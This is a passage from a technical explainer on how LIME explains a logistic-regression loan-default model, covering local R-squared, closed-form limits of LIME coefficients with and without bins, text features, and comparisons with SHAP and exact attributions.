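In both cases, LIME then fits the linear model again on the chosen features, with the penalty of 1. For a table, LIME looks for 10 features by default, so it uses the second method for the loan applicant and keeps all three features. If the user asked for two features, LIME would use forward selection instead and keep debt and income.

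For tables, feature selection mostly shortens the list. The binary features are almost uncorrelated, so leaving the open accounts feature out of the model hardly changes the coefficients for debt and income. In text samples the features are correlated, because LIME first chooses how many words to remove from each sample, so leaving some words out of the model shifts the coefficients of the others. Someone who wants a short list of words without this shift can turn selection off and read only the top few lines. This also avoids Lasso's tendency to select different words from run to run.

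When binning is off, the second method ranks features by the coefficient times the instance's standardised value, which has the same form as the exact attribution. Income would therefore rank last for a borrower with exactly average income, however large its coefficient. Forward selection doesn't rank features this way, so asking for six features rather than seven can change which ones appear at the top.

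### What the local R-squared measures

LIME calculates one measure of how well the surrogate fits, the weighted R-squared:

R² = 1 − Σ πᵢ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ πᵢ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here ŷᵢ is the surrogate's prediction for sample i and ȳ is the weighted average of the model's probabilities. A value of 1 means the surrogate reproduces every probability, and 0 means it does no better than predicting ȳ every time. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing this kind of estimate to the user. The package stores it with the explanation but leaves it out of the bar chart, so many users probably never see it.

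For the loan applicant, R² is about 0.52. A comparison of four versions of the same explanation shows that the curve of the sigmoid contributes very little to this low value, even though a straight line cannot follow it exactly.

| Output that LIME explains | R² with binning | R² without binning |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Log-odds | 0.46 | 1.00 |

Although the log-odds are an exact weighted sum of the three features, the binned surrogate captures less than half of their variance. It loses about 9% of the variance because it cannot distinguish values within the same bin, such as debts of 0.7 and 2.5. Most of the loss occurs because a 0 for debt can mean any of the three lower bins, which range from far below average to slightly above it, and the surrogate has to give them all the same value.

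R² therefore depends heavily on which bins the instance is in. If a borrower has a debt of 0.3 and the same income and number of open accounts as the applicant, all three features are in middle bins. A 0 for debt then covers both the highest and the lowest values, whose effects largely cancel. R² falls to about 0.02, or 0.04 if LIME explains the log-odds, even though the model is the same.

A low R² is thus weak evidence that a logistic regression behaves in a complicated way near the instance, but it does show that the surrogate is a bad substitute for the model. LIME also returns the surrogate's prediction for the instance, which is a useful second check. For the applicant, this is about 0.68, compared with the model's 0.77.

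A surrogate can have a high R² and still be wrong about the instance it is meant to explain. LIME computes R² over all the weighted samples it used to fit the surrogate, and most of them are far from the instance.

Some recent work replaces the linear surrogate with a tree. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) explains a neural network on eight datasets. Trees with smoothed splits had a higher R² than the linear surrogate on seven of them, for example 0.96 against 0.30 on California house prices. *Comparative Analysis of Surrogate Model Architectures for LIME for Intrusion Detection Enhancement* (Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene) reports R² values near 1 for ordinary trees, though a deep enough tree can reach such values by memorising the samples it was fitted to. The log-odds of a logistic regression have no thresholds or interactions for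 a tree to find, and on the applicant's binary features even the best possible tree would raise the R² of 0.52 by less than 0.01.

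## What LIME's coefficients equal when the model is a logistic regression

For most models, the only way to find out what LIME will report is to run it. A logistic regression is simple enough to work out LIME's coefficients on paper, as the values that the runs approach when the number of samples is large. They depend mainly on whether LIME explains the log-odds or the probability, and on whether it cuts the features into bins. For the loan applicant they come to:

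| What LIME explains | Debt | Income | Open accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds, without bins | 1.2 | −0.8 | 0.1 |
| Probability, without bins | 0.24 | −0.16 | 0.02 |
| Log-odds, with quartile bins | 2.2 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| Probability, with quartile bins (the default) | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.007 |

The top row reproduces the model's own coefficients. Explaining the probability without bins shrinks all three by the same factor. With bins, each feature has its own factor, and income changes sign because its binary feature indicates an income in the applicant's below-average range rather than a higher income.

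### Log-odds without bins

To explain the log-odds, a user gives LIME a function that returns the model's weighted sum instead of the probability, and runs LIME in its regression mode. The output for every perturbed sample is then exactly linear in the features. A surrogate with the model's own coefficients makes no error on any sample, and no surrogate can do better than that. The algebra is just as short. Let X hold one row per sample, with a 1 for the intercept followed by the feature values, and let W hold the weights. The outputs are y = Xβ, so weighted least squares gives

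b = (XᵀWX)⁻¹ XᵀWy = (XᵀWX)⁻¹ XᵀWX β = β

Here b stands for the surrogate's coefficients and β for the model's. The weights cancel, so b doesn't depend on the kernel width or on where LIME draws the samples, as long as the inverse exists. For three features, four samples that do not all lie in one plane are enough, and the other 4,996 in a run with LIME's default settings don't change the coefficients. For example, the default model gives log-odds of −1 for the average borrower, 0.2 for a borrower with one more unit of debt, −1.8 for one with one more unit of income and −0.9 for one with one more unit of open accounts. Subtracting −1 from the last three figures gives the coefficients, 1.2, −0.8 and 0.1.

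In practice, the package's ridge penalty shrinks the applicant's coefficients by about 0.1%, so the coefficient for debt is 1.199. LIME also standardises the features before it fits the surrogate, so each coefficient is per standard deviation of its feature. If the model used income in dollars, with a coefficient of −0.00004 and a standard deviation of $20,000, LIME would still report −0.8.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, turn this property into a test for explanation methods, which they call model recovery. If the model belongs to the family of surrogates, the method should return the model. They also prove that when the model is outside that family, an explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood always fits badly in some other neighbourhood, with an error at least as large as the distance between the model and the nearest surrogate. For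 the log-odds of a logistic regression that distance is zero, so one explanation is right everywhere. The probability is not a linear function of the features, so every explanation of it applies only to a particular neighbourhood.

### Probabilities without bins

The slopes of the best-fitting line have a simple form when LIME draws its samples from a normal distribution, even though a straight line cannot match the sigmoid exactly. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) derive this form in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* for a simplified version of LIME called C-LIME (the C stands for "continuous"). C-LIME draws samples from a normal distribution centred on the instance and fits a linear model to them by ordinary least squares, with no bins, weights or penalty.

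Take a single feature first. C-LIME draws values a around the instance's value x with variance σ², and the model returns f(a). With many samples, the least-squares slope is the covariance of a and f(a) divided by the variance of a:

b = E[(a − x) f(a)] / σ²

The normal density φ has a convenient derivative, φ′(a) = −(a − x) φ(a) / σ². Replacing (a − x) φ(a) in the expectation by −σ² φ′(a) and integrating by parts moves the derivative from φ to f:

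E[(a − x) f(a)] = −σ² ∫ f(a) φ′(a) da = σ² ∫ f′(a) φ(a) da = σ² E[f′(a)]

This is Stein's lemma. The slope of the fitted line therefore equals the average slope of the model over the samples. The lemma also holds for several features, including correlated ones. In a logistic regression, the slope with respect to feature j is p(1 − p)βⱼ at every point, so

bⱼ = βⱼ × E[p(1 − p)]

Because the average of p(1 − p) is the same for every feature, the surrogate's coefficients keep the signs, ranking and ratios of the model's coefficients, here 12 to −8 to 1. They are at most a quarter the size of the model's coefficients, and much smaller where the model is nearly certain. The paper's proportionality result is stated for linear functions, but its proof uses only the fact that the output depends on a weighted sum of the features, so it also covers logistic regression.

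Another method, SmoothGrad, also computes an average of slopes. It adds random noise to the input many times, calculates the model's gradient for each noisy copy and averages the results. Agarwal and colleagues prove that SmoothGrad and C-LIME agree in expectation for any model when they use the same noise. They checked this on small neural networks for one simulated dataset and two real ones, which cover Polish company bankruptcies and online purchases. The two explanations became more similar as the number of samples grew, and they agreed closely with about 100 samples. SmoothGrad has an advantage for a logistic regression because every gradient already has the right ratios, whereas C-LIME estimates the slopes from the model's outputs and gets the ratios right only on average.

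LIME itself weights its samples, but this changes little in the argument. A normal density multiplied by LIME's kernel is another, narrower normal density. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, give its centre and variance for draws centred on the training mean μ and an instance ξ:

centre = (ν²μ + σ²ξ) / (ν² + σ²), variance = ν²σ² / (ν² + σ²)

With the default width of 1.30 and standardised features, the weighted samples have a standard deviation of 0.79, and their centre lies 37% of the way from the average borrower to the applicant. Stein's lemma then applies to this narrower distribution. The table compares the results for the applicant and the low-risk borrower from the first section, whose default probability is 0.05.

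| Where the slope is averaged | Applicant: average p(1 − p) | Applicant: debt | Low-risk borrower: average p(1 − p) | Low-risk borrower: debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the borrower only (exact slope) | 0.176 | 0.21 | 0.045 | 0.05 |
| C-LIME, standard deviation 1 | 0.153 | 0.18 | 0.070 | 0.08 |
| LIME, draws centred on the borrower | 0.162 | 0.19 | 0.063 | 0.08 |
| LIME, draws centred on the training mean | 0.197 | 0.24 | 0.132 | 0.16 |

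All the methods give fairly similar results for the applicant. For the low-risk borrower, LIME with its usual centring gives a coefficient three times the exact slope, because most of its weight falls on borrowers about whom the model is less certain. LIME therefore makes the model look only one and a half times as sensitive to debt for the applicant as for the low-risk borrower, when it is actually four times as sensitive. So without bins, LIME can be trusted to compare features for one person, but not the same feature between two people.

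The ridge penalty also preserves the ratios between coefficients if all features have the same variance. Agarwal and colleagues show that adding a ridge penalty with weight λ to the average squared error changes the variance σ² in the denominator to σ² + λ, which shrinks every coefficient by the same factor. At σ = 1, a λ of 1 would halve them. But LIME sums the squared errors instead of averaging them, so with 5,000 unweighted samples its penalty of 1 corresponds to a λ of only 0.0002.

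All of this assumes that the reader knows what kind of model LIME is explaining. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that a local explanation reveals nothing definite about a model unless something else is known about it, such as that it is simple. For example, a reader who sees coefficients of 0.24, −0.16 and 0.02 can conclude that debt has 1.5 times the weight of income for every borrower if they know the model is a logistic regression. Otherwise, the model might behave quite differently for slightly different borrowers.

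### The limit with bins

Bins break the link between LIME's coefficients and the slopes of the model. Han and colleagues go so far as to say that fitting a surrogate with 0/1 inputs to a model with continuous inputs is not true function approximation, since the two functions do not even take the same inputs. The coefficients still have an exact limit, which Theorem 1 of *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* gives for almost any model, together with a bound on the number of samples needed to get near it. With q bins per feature and d features, the limit is

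bⱼ = c⁻ᵈ × [ q²c²/(qc − 1) × E(π zⱼ f) − qc/(qc − 1) × E(π f) ]

c = 1/q + (1 − 1/q) exp(−1/(2ν²))

Here f is the model's output for a sample, zⱼ is the sample's jth binary feature, π is the sample's weight, and E is the average over LIME's draws. The number c is the average factor by which one feature reduces the weight. For the applicant, c is 0.81, so the average weight is 0.81³, or about 0.53.

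The formula looks worse than it is. After weighting, the share of samples with zⱼ = 1 is 1/(qc), which is 0.31 for each of the applicant's features. Substituting this share turns the limit into a difference between two weighted averages:

bⱼ = average of f when zⱼ = 1 − average of f when zⱼ = 0

The binary features are independent in the weighted data, so least squares can treat each one separately. The least-squares slope on a single 0/1 variable is always the difference between the two group averages.

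With a very wide kernel all the weights approach 1, and the limit becomes

bⱼ = q/(q − 1) × [ E(f when zⱼ = 1) − E(f) ]

The factor q/(q − 1) is there because E(f) includes the samples from the instance's own bin. With quartiles it is 4/3.

A feature the model does not use has no effect on either average, so its LIME coefficient is zero in the limit. For example, if a logistic regression has a coefficient of zero for age, LIME will also give age a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. This holds for probabilities as well as log-odds.

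### Log-odds with bins

For a weighted sum of features, the difference between the averages simplifies further. The other features have the same average whether or not feature j is in the instance's bin, so their terms cancel. All the bins that don't match get the same weight, so the average over them is a plain average. What remains is Corollary 4 of *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*:

bⱼ = βⱼ × average over the other bins of (m* − m)

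where m* is the average of LIME's draws in the instance's bin and m is the average of its draws in another bin. The surrogate's coefficient is the model's coefficient times the average gap between the instance's bin and the rest.

For debt, LIME's draws average −1.38, −0.33, 0.33 and 1.38 in the four bins. The applicant is in the top bin, and the other three average −0.46. The gap is therefore 1.84, and the coefficient is 1.2 × 1.84 = 2.2. (The training data in the top bin average 1.27, which would give a coefficient of 2.0. LIME's draws average slightly more because cutting a bell curve off at the lower edge of the bin removes more from its left side than from its right.) Income is in the second bin, with a gap of −0.44 and a coefficient of −0.8 × −0.44 = 0.35. Open accounts are in the third bin, with a gap of 0.44 and a coefficient of 0.04.

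*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* compares the prediction with runs of LIME on linear models with 10 and 20 features. In each case, LIME explained the same instance 100 times with 5,000 samples, and the coefficients clustered around the predicted values.

Under the corollary, LIME's output resembles the exact attribution, which is the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. If the overall mean is zero and the q bins are equally likely, the other bins average −m*/(q − 1), where m* is the mean of the borrower's bin, so the gap between the two is m* × q/(q − 1). With quartiles, LIME's coefficient is therefore 4/3 of the exact attribution for a borrower whose value equals the bin's mean. The applicant's exact attributions were 1.8, 0.4 and 0.02, compared with LIME's 2.2, 0.35 and 0.04.

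Replacing each borrower's values with bin averages can change how the features rank. For a borrower with a debt of 0.1 and an income of −0.6, the exact attributions are 0.12 for debt and 0.48 for income. LIME gives 0.53 for debt and 0.35 for income, however many samples it uses, because it treats a debt of 0.1 the same as a debt of 0.6.

In their 2021 comparison on 20 datasets, Rahnama and colleagues had LIME explain the log-odds of logistic regressions and compared its ranking of the features with that of the exact terms. The rank correlation was low or even negative in some cases, and depended heavily on how the data had been preprocessed. LIME did better than SHAP when the comparison used the size of the scores (Euclidean or cosine similarity) instead of their ranks. The low rank correlations are probably due in part to the exact terms, which do not subtract the mean. If the coefficient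 for age is 0.02, the exact term for someone aged 30 is always 0.6. With bins, LIME compares that person with other age groups and gives a negative coefficient if 30 is young for the dataset. Centring the data removes this disagreement, though the rounding to bins remains.

The kernel width does not appear in the corollary. With the package's default weights, it has no effect on how LIME explains the log-odds of a logistic regression with bins, apart from the ridge penalty. LIME can be sensitive to the width in other cases. *Regional Explanations* (2026) reports that slightly different widths could give very different coefficients on a German credit dataset, and that 20% of the coefficients changed sign.

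The immunity depends on measuring distance by counting bins. Garreau and von Luxburg analyse a variant that still fits the surrogate to binary features but computes the weights from the actual distance between the values. Samples at the near end of a bin then count more than those at the far end, and the gap between bins depends on the kernel width. Their example is the function 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight other features that don't affect it. At a width of 1, the variant gives coefficients of about 11.4 for x₁, −4.1 for x₂ and zero for the other features, so x₁ looks nearly three times as important as x₂ even though they matter equally to the function. At a width of 0.53, the coefficient of x₂ is zero.

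A feature's coefficient is zero when the weighted centre of the samples is exactly in the middle of the instance's bin, because the average inside the bin then equals the average outside it. For the applicant's income, this would happen at a width of about 0.69. The coefficient would be positive at larger widths and negative at smaller ones. Anyone who changes the package's distance to use raw values but keeps the bins would have this problem.

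### Probabilities with bins

By default, LIME bins the features and fits the model's probabilities, so the sigmoid and the bins interact. The limit is still the difference between two averages, but these are now averages of probabilities, so the other features no longer cancel. The table shows the model's average probability of default over LIME's draws in each bin, for a very wide kernel.

| Bin | Debt | Income |
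|---|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | 0.092 | 0.519 |
| Second quarter | 0.230 | 0.364 |
| Third quarter | 0.373 | 0.277 |
| Top quarter | 0.632 | 0.166 |

The applicant's debt is in the top quarter. The other three bins average 0.232, so the coefficient for debt is 0.632 − 0.232 = 0.40. Income is in the second quarter, so its coefficient is 0.364 minus the average of the other three bins, which is 0.04. The same calculation for open accounts gives 0.007. At the default kernel width, the three coefficients are 0.40, 0.05 and 0.007, so the wide-kernel formula is a good approximation here.

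These numbers are not proportional to the model's coefficients. Debt has 1.5 times the weight of income in the model but about eight times its coefficient in the explanation. Most of the difference comes from the bins, since debt is in an outer bin and income in a middle one. The ratio is already about six when LIME explains the log-odds. The sigmoid adds a distortion that no fixed factor per bin can describe. If the applicant's income moved from the second quarter to the third, the coefficient would change from 0.35 to −0.35 for the log-odds, but from 0.04 to −0.07 for the probability. The two quarters are mirror images, but the default probability rises faster towards the poor end than it falls towards the rich end. The high probabilities in the bottom quarter therefore raise the average that LIME compares both quarters with.

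Because the averages run over all the other features, each LIME coefficient also depends on the whole model. A larger debt coefficient or a different intercept in the model would change LIME's coefficient for income, even if the model's coefficient for income stayed at −0.8.

Garreau and von Luxburg prove that, for linear functions, the surrogate's prediction for the instance generally stays a fixed distance from the model's, however many samples LIME draws. The surrogate's prediction of 0.68 for the applicant, where the model predicts 0.77, is the same kind of error.

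### When a coefficient cancels

When LIME bins a feature, the feature's coefficient is a difference between averages, which can be zero even when the feature matters a great deal. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* shows this with five bins instead of four. If the feature's distribution is symmetric, the average in the middle bin equals the overall mean, and so does the average across the other four bins, because the two high bins balance the two low ones. The difference is then zero, and so is the coefficient in a log-odds explanation, whatever weight the model gives the feature.

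With five equal bins, the middle bin for the loan data runs from −0.25 to 0.25. A borrower with a debt of 0.2 falls in this bin, so LIME would give debt a coefficient of zero. LIME's coefficient would still be zero if the model's coefficient for debt were 12 instead of 1.2.

LIME's coefficient for debt is plainly wrong as a description of the model's slope, but nearly right as an attribution, because a borrower with average debt has little debt-related risk to explain. The exact attribution is 0.24 for a debt of 0.2. For a debt of 0, both the exact attribution and LIME's coefficient are zero.

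The package's quartiles avoid an exact cancellation because an even number of equal bins has no middle bin. Deciles avoid it too, but the two central deciles nearly cancel. A debt of 0.2 gets a coefficient of 0.17 with deciles and 0.53 with quartiles. The number of bins can be odd if the user chooses the entropy rule, or if several percentiles coincide and LIME merges them.

When LIME explains probabilities, cancellation can also happen with its default four bins, where it is harder to justify. Suppose the loan-default model had an intercept of −4 instead of −1. The average probability of default in LIME's samples would fall from about a third to about 4%, a more ordinary figure for a lender. The averages for the four income bins, from lowest to highest income, would be 0.092, 0.044, 0.027 and 0.013. The applicant is in the second bin, at 0.044, and the other three bins also average 0.044.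 LIME would therefore give income a coefficient of practically zero, compared with 0.10 for debt.

Yet the model's coefficient for income is still −0.8, and the applicant's exact attribution for income is still 0.4, more than a fifth of that for debt. If defaults were rarer still, LIME's coefficient for income would turn negative, as if a below-average income made the applicant safer. This happens because the sigmoid rises almost exponentially at low probabilities, so the few very risky borrowers in the bottom income bin dominate the average over the three bins the applicant is not in. The same problem can arise in real applications of logistic regression, many of which concern rare events such as fraud or surgical complications. Explaining the log-odds instead of the probability avoids it, because LIME's coefficient for income is then 0.35 whatever the intercept.

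### Words in a text

Text has no bins, and the log-odds of a logistic regression on word counts are exactly linear in LIME's binary features. The argument for unbinned tables therefore applies, and LIME returns each word's coefficient times its count. If "terrible" has a coefficient of −2 and occurs twice, its coefficient in the explanation is −4, apart from the effects of the ridge penalty and any selection of words.

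Many text models use TF-IDF values instead of counts. A word's TF-IDF value is high if the word is frequent in the document and rare in the other documents. The usual version then scales each document's values so that their squares add up to 1. Deleting some words therefore makes the values of the rest larger, so the log-odds are no longer linear in the binary features.

Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, work out what LIME returns for a linear model on such values. If λⱼ is the model's coefficient for a word and φⱼ is the word's TF-IDF value in the document, then for a very wide kernel and a document with many words

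bⱼ ≈ 1.36 × λⱼ × φⱼ

The result applies to logistic regression if LIME explains the log-odds. The constant is the same for every word, so the explanation ranks the words by their true contributions. A word that the model ignores gets a coefficient close to zero.

The constant is greater than 1 because of the rescaling. In a typical sample that keeps a given word, LIME has removed about a third of the other words, and the rescaling multiplies the word's value by about 1.22. In a typical sample that keeps two given words, the factor is about 1.15. The least-squares solution combines these factors as 3 × 1.22 − 2 × 1.15 = 1.36.

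Mardaoui and Garreau compared the formula with 100 runs of LIME on a document with 29 distinct words. The match was very good, which surprised them, because the runs used the default kernel and the formula assumes an infinitely wide one. The match is partly luck, because two errors nearly cancel. The first is that the factors 1.22 and 1.15 are the rescaling for the average share of removed words, not the average of the rescaling over all samples. Averaging over all samples gives a constant of 1.6 for a long document with equally weighted words and an infinitely wide kernel. The second error is the assumption of an infinitely wide kernel. The default kernel gives little weight to samples that have lost most of their words, which have the largest rescaling, so it lowers the constant to about 1.3. The ranking of the words does not depend on the constant, so the main conclusion still holds.

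When LIME explains the probability, its coefficients have no equally simple formula. With a wide kernel, a word's coefficient is roughly the model's average output when the word is present minus the same average for the other words, up to a constant. In a review full of strongly positive words, the predicted probability of a positive review stays close to 1 after LIME deletes any one of them, so all the coefficients can be small even though each word adds a lot to the log-odds.

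Despite the favourable theory, LIME has performed badly in at least one practical test. *Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff* (2021) compares explanations of a logistic regression on clinical notes with the words' true contributions. SHAP's list of top words matched the true list almost exactly, while LIME's shared only two entries with it, "intubated" and "unrespons" (a shortened form of "unresponsive"). The paper attributes this to LIME's known lack of robustness, but the choice of sampler may also have contributed. The researchers used the interpret library, which offers LIME's version for tables rather than the one for text. With the table sampler, a word that occurs in 1% of the notes would be present in only about 50 of 5,000 samples, which would make its coefficient very noisy. With the text sampler, each word of the note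 is present in about half of the samples.

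## How to read the attributions for one prediction

With its default settings, LIME explains the loan applicant's predicted default probability of 0.77 in three lines:

| Condition | Weight |
|---|---|
| Debt > 0.67 | 0.40 |
| −0.67 < Income ≤ 0 | 0.05 |
| 0 < Open accounts ≤ 0.67 | 0.007 |

Each weight is a difference between two average predicted probabilities. The average for samples with debt in the top quarter is about 40 percentage points higher than the average for the other samples. A positive weight counts towards the class that LIME is explaining, which is the class coded as 1 unless the user chooses another. Here, that class is loan default. If the lender had coded "repaid" as 1, all three weights would keep their sizes and change their signs.

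If the applicant's debt fell from 1.5 to 0.66, just below the boundary of the top quarter, the predicted probability would fall by 22 points, from 0.77 to 0.55. The 0.40 therefore does not measure the effect of leaving the top quarter. The applicant would need a roughly average debt to lower the probability by 40 points.

Income is probably the line readers will most often misread. Its weight is positive, at 0.05, although higher income means lower risk in this model. The weight means that borrowers in the applicant's income range, the second-lowest quarter, have a slightly higher average risk than all other borrowers combined. It doesn't show whether a change in income would raise or lower the applicant's risk, because it covers moves out of the range in both directions. An income typical of the third quarter would lower the applicant's probability from 0.77 to 0.64, while one typical of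 the bottom quarter would raise it to 0.87.

With binning off, the lines contain no ranges and the weights are slopes per standard deviation: 0.24 for debt, −0.16 for income and 0.02 for open accounts. Income now has a negative sign, although the applicant and the model are the same. To find how much the applicant's income contributed, a reader has to multiply the slope by the applicant's value. The result is −0.16 × −0.5 = 0.08, which is positive again. Checking whether a line contains a range helps a reader interpret its sign correctly.

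### Why the weights do not add up to the prediction

Dieber and Kirrane (2020), in *Why model why?*, showed LIME's output for a rain forecast to six people who had never used such a tool, three of whom knew some machine learning. Only one could say why the model had made its prediction. All six had trouble with the weights, partly because the numbers did not seem to add up. They rated the output 3.7 out of 10 for interpretability, and rated a second output 7.7 after a short explanation of its parts. Six people are too few to measure anything precisely, but the output clearly needs an explanation.

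Two of the six concluded that the weights were probabilities because they lay between 0 and 1. Dieber and Kirrane count this as correct, but it is wrong because a weight, unlike a probability, can be negative.

The weights and the surrogate's intercept, which the bar chart leaves out, add up to the surrogate's prediction. For the applicant, the intercept is about 0.22, which is the surrogate's prediction for someone outside the applicant's range on all three features. Adding the weights of 0.40, 0.05 and 0.007 gives 0.68, whereas the model's prediction is 0.77. In one of the rain forecasts, humidity had a weight of 0.31 although the predicted probability of rain was 0.21. This is possible because a weight is not a share of the probability.

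*Proposed Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Explainable Machine Learning* (2019) shows a more careful way to read such output. It fits a local linear model to a credit-card default model's predictions for customers who were late with recent payments. Before using the coefficients, it checks that the intercept (0.77) makes sense for such risky customers and that the fit is reasonable (R² = 0.73). The applicant's explanation has an R² of only 0.52. R² can also help readers judge an explanation. In the rain study, four of the six people noticed that it was low and doubted the explanation once the interviewer had told them what R² means.

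### Four numbers for each feature

LIME's weight is one of four numbers that an analyst might call the importance of debt for this applicant.

| Number | Debt | Income | Open accounts | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's coefficient (log-odds per unit) | 1.2 | −0.8 | 0.1 | How much does one more unit change any borrower's log-odds? |
| Slope of the probability (per unit) | 0.21 | −0.14 | 0.02 | How fast does this applicant's probability change if the feature changes slightly? |
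| Exact attribution (log-odds) | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.02 | How far does this applicant's value move the log-odds from the average borrower's? |
| LIME's default weight (probability) | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.007 | How much higher is the average prediction in this applicant's range than in the other ranges? |

Debt outweighs income by 1.5 to 1 in the first two rows, by 4.5 to 1 in the third and by about 8 to 1 in the fourth. All four ratios are correct, but only the third row shows how much each fact about an applicant counted, which is what a rejected applicant usually wants to know. The slope suits someone who wants to know what a small change would do. It is hard to think of anyone who would choose LIME's attributions if the other three were available.

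SHAP also returns the exact attribution for the log-odds when the features are independent. It uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. SHAP adds the features one at a time, records how much each changes the expected output, and averages over every possible order. The order makes no difference in a weighted sum, so *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* derives each SHAP value as the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) proves the same for linear models with several outputs, where each SHAP value depends only on its own feature if the features are independent.

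The order does matter for probabilities. Starting from the average borrower, the applicant's Shapley values are 0.42 for debt, 0.08 for income and 0.004 for open accounts. They add up exactly to the rise in probability from 0.27 to 0.77. LIME's weights are in the same units and close to the Shapley values, but they don't add up to that rise.

The difference comes from how the two methods weight their samples. SHAP can also fit a linear model to 0/1 features, but it gives infinite weight to the sample with every feature present and the one with every feature absent. The fitted model must therefore match the prediction for the first sample and the baseline for the second. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* shows that LIME's weights, which Ribeiro and colleagues chose by judgement, do not produce Shapley values.

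### How correlated features share credit

The default model's three features are independent, so it is clear which of them a prediction should be attributed to. Features in real credit data are often correlated, which makes the attribution open to dispute. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018) points out that even a purely additive model has no unique additive explanation if its components are correlated. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compare the two main ways to attribute a prediction to correlated features.

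The first, which they call interventional, changes one feature and leaves the others alone. For a linear model this gives the coefficient times the distance from the mean, whatever the correlations. The second, called observational, also updates what one would expect of the other features. Someone who learns that a borrower has a large loan will expect a large monthly payment too, so the loan gets some of the credit for the payment. For two standardised features with correlation ρ and normally distributed values, the observational attribution of the first is

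β₁x₁ + ½ρ(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂)

and the second loses exactly what the first gains. One example in the paper is a model with coefficients of 1, 2 and 3 and an input where every feature equals 1. The attributions are 1, 2 and 3 if the features are independent. If the last two have a correlation of 0.8, their attributions become 2.4 and 2.6.

Observational attribution can give credit to a feature that the model ignores. Suppose the lender also records credit-card balances, which have a correlation of 0.6 with debt, but doesn't use them in the model. If the applicant's balance is one standard deviation above average, it gets 0.36 of the 1.8 previously attributed to debt. Chen and colleagues show this effect with health survey data on 25,535 people. Their linear model of five-year mortality did not include body mass index, but it still received credit because it was correlated with features that the model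 used.

LIME's attributions are interventional. LIME draws each feature separately, so the weight of a feature the model doesn't use tends to zero, however strongly that feature correlates with the others. This is right for explaining what the model does with its inputs. It is less useful for finding out whether the model indirectly uses a forbidden characteristic, such as ethnicity, through correlated features, because LIME gives that characteristic no weight even if the lender includes it in the table. Observational attributions can reveal such a link, but so can a simple check of the correlations. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) computes both kinds of attribution for linear models of US census data.

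### Why none of these numbers is a causal effect

A rejected applicant may well ask what to change. The exact attribution shows what would change the model's prediction. If the applicant's debt fell to the average, the log-odds would fall by 1.8 and the predicted probability would fall from 0.77 to 0.36.

Chen and colleagues tested this kind of advice on a logistic regression of loan defaults at LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by each of the two kinds of attribution, then set up to ten of them to the mean, one after another. The predicted log-odds fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. This was certain to happen, because setting a feature to its mean changes the log-odds of a linear model by exactly that feature's interventional attribution. The experiment illustrates well what the attributions are for, but it isn't independent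 evidence that they are right.

The attribution for debt also doesn't show whether reducing debt would make an applicant less likely to default. An applicant who repays the bank with money from relatives has less debt in the lender's records, but may be no better able to repay a new loan. The model learned that borrowers with less debt default less often, and some of them have less debt because they have steadier jobs.

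*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* recounts a well-known example in which a model predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma, probably because hospitals treated those patients faster. In a logistic regression with this flaw, the coefficient, the slope, the exact attribution and LIME's weight would all show asthma lowering an asthmatic patient's predicted risk. All four would describe the model correctly, but a hospital that took them as medical advice would delay treatment for the people who need it soonest. The explanation is useful because a doctor who sees it will notice that something is wrong with the model.

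Observational attributions sometimes identify real causes better than interventional ones do. Chen and colleagues took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a Lasso regression, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by observational attribution found more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional attribution, because observational attribution also gives credit to the dropped genes. But it gives credit to every correlated gene, whether or not that gene affects the response, so the ranking is at best a list of candidates for further experiments.

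### From one borrower to the whole model

A feature can be decisive for one person but nearly irrelevant overall. Suppose the default model had a fourth feature, past bankruptcy, with a coefficient of 3, and 1% of borrowers had been bankrupt. For such a borrower, the exact attribution is 3 × (1 − 0.01) = 2.97, compared with the applicant's 1.8 for debt. Over all borrowers, its average size is 0.06, compared with 0.96 for debt. Conversely, debt has the largest coefficient of the original three features, but its attribution is zero for anyone with exactly average debt.

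Analysts often average local attributions over a dataset to get a global ranking. For a logistic regression we can check what this recovers.

| Number | Debt | Income | Ratio of sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's coefficient | 1.2 | −0.8 | 1.5 |
| Exact attribution, plain average | 0 | 0 | none |
| Exact attribution, average size | 0.96 | 0.64 | 1.5 |
| LIME's default weight, average size | 0.23 | 0.15 | 1.55 |

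The plain average of the attributions is useless because distances from the mean always cancel out. Averaging their absolute sizes recovers the ratio between the coefficients if the features are standardised and their distributions have the same shape. LIME's weights made debt look eight times as important as income for the applicant, but over all borrowers the ratio is, surprisingly, almost exactly that of the model. Each feature falls in outer bins as often as in middle ones, so the distortions largely even out. LIME's figures in the table are for a very wide kernel.

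This agrees with *A comparative study of additive local explanation methods based on feature influences*, which tested several methods on 304 datasets and found that LIME and SHAP give intelligible global explanations but lack precision locally. The lack of local precision is a problem for LIME because people use it mainly to explain single predictions.

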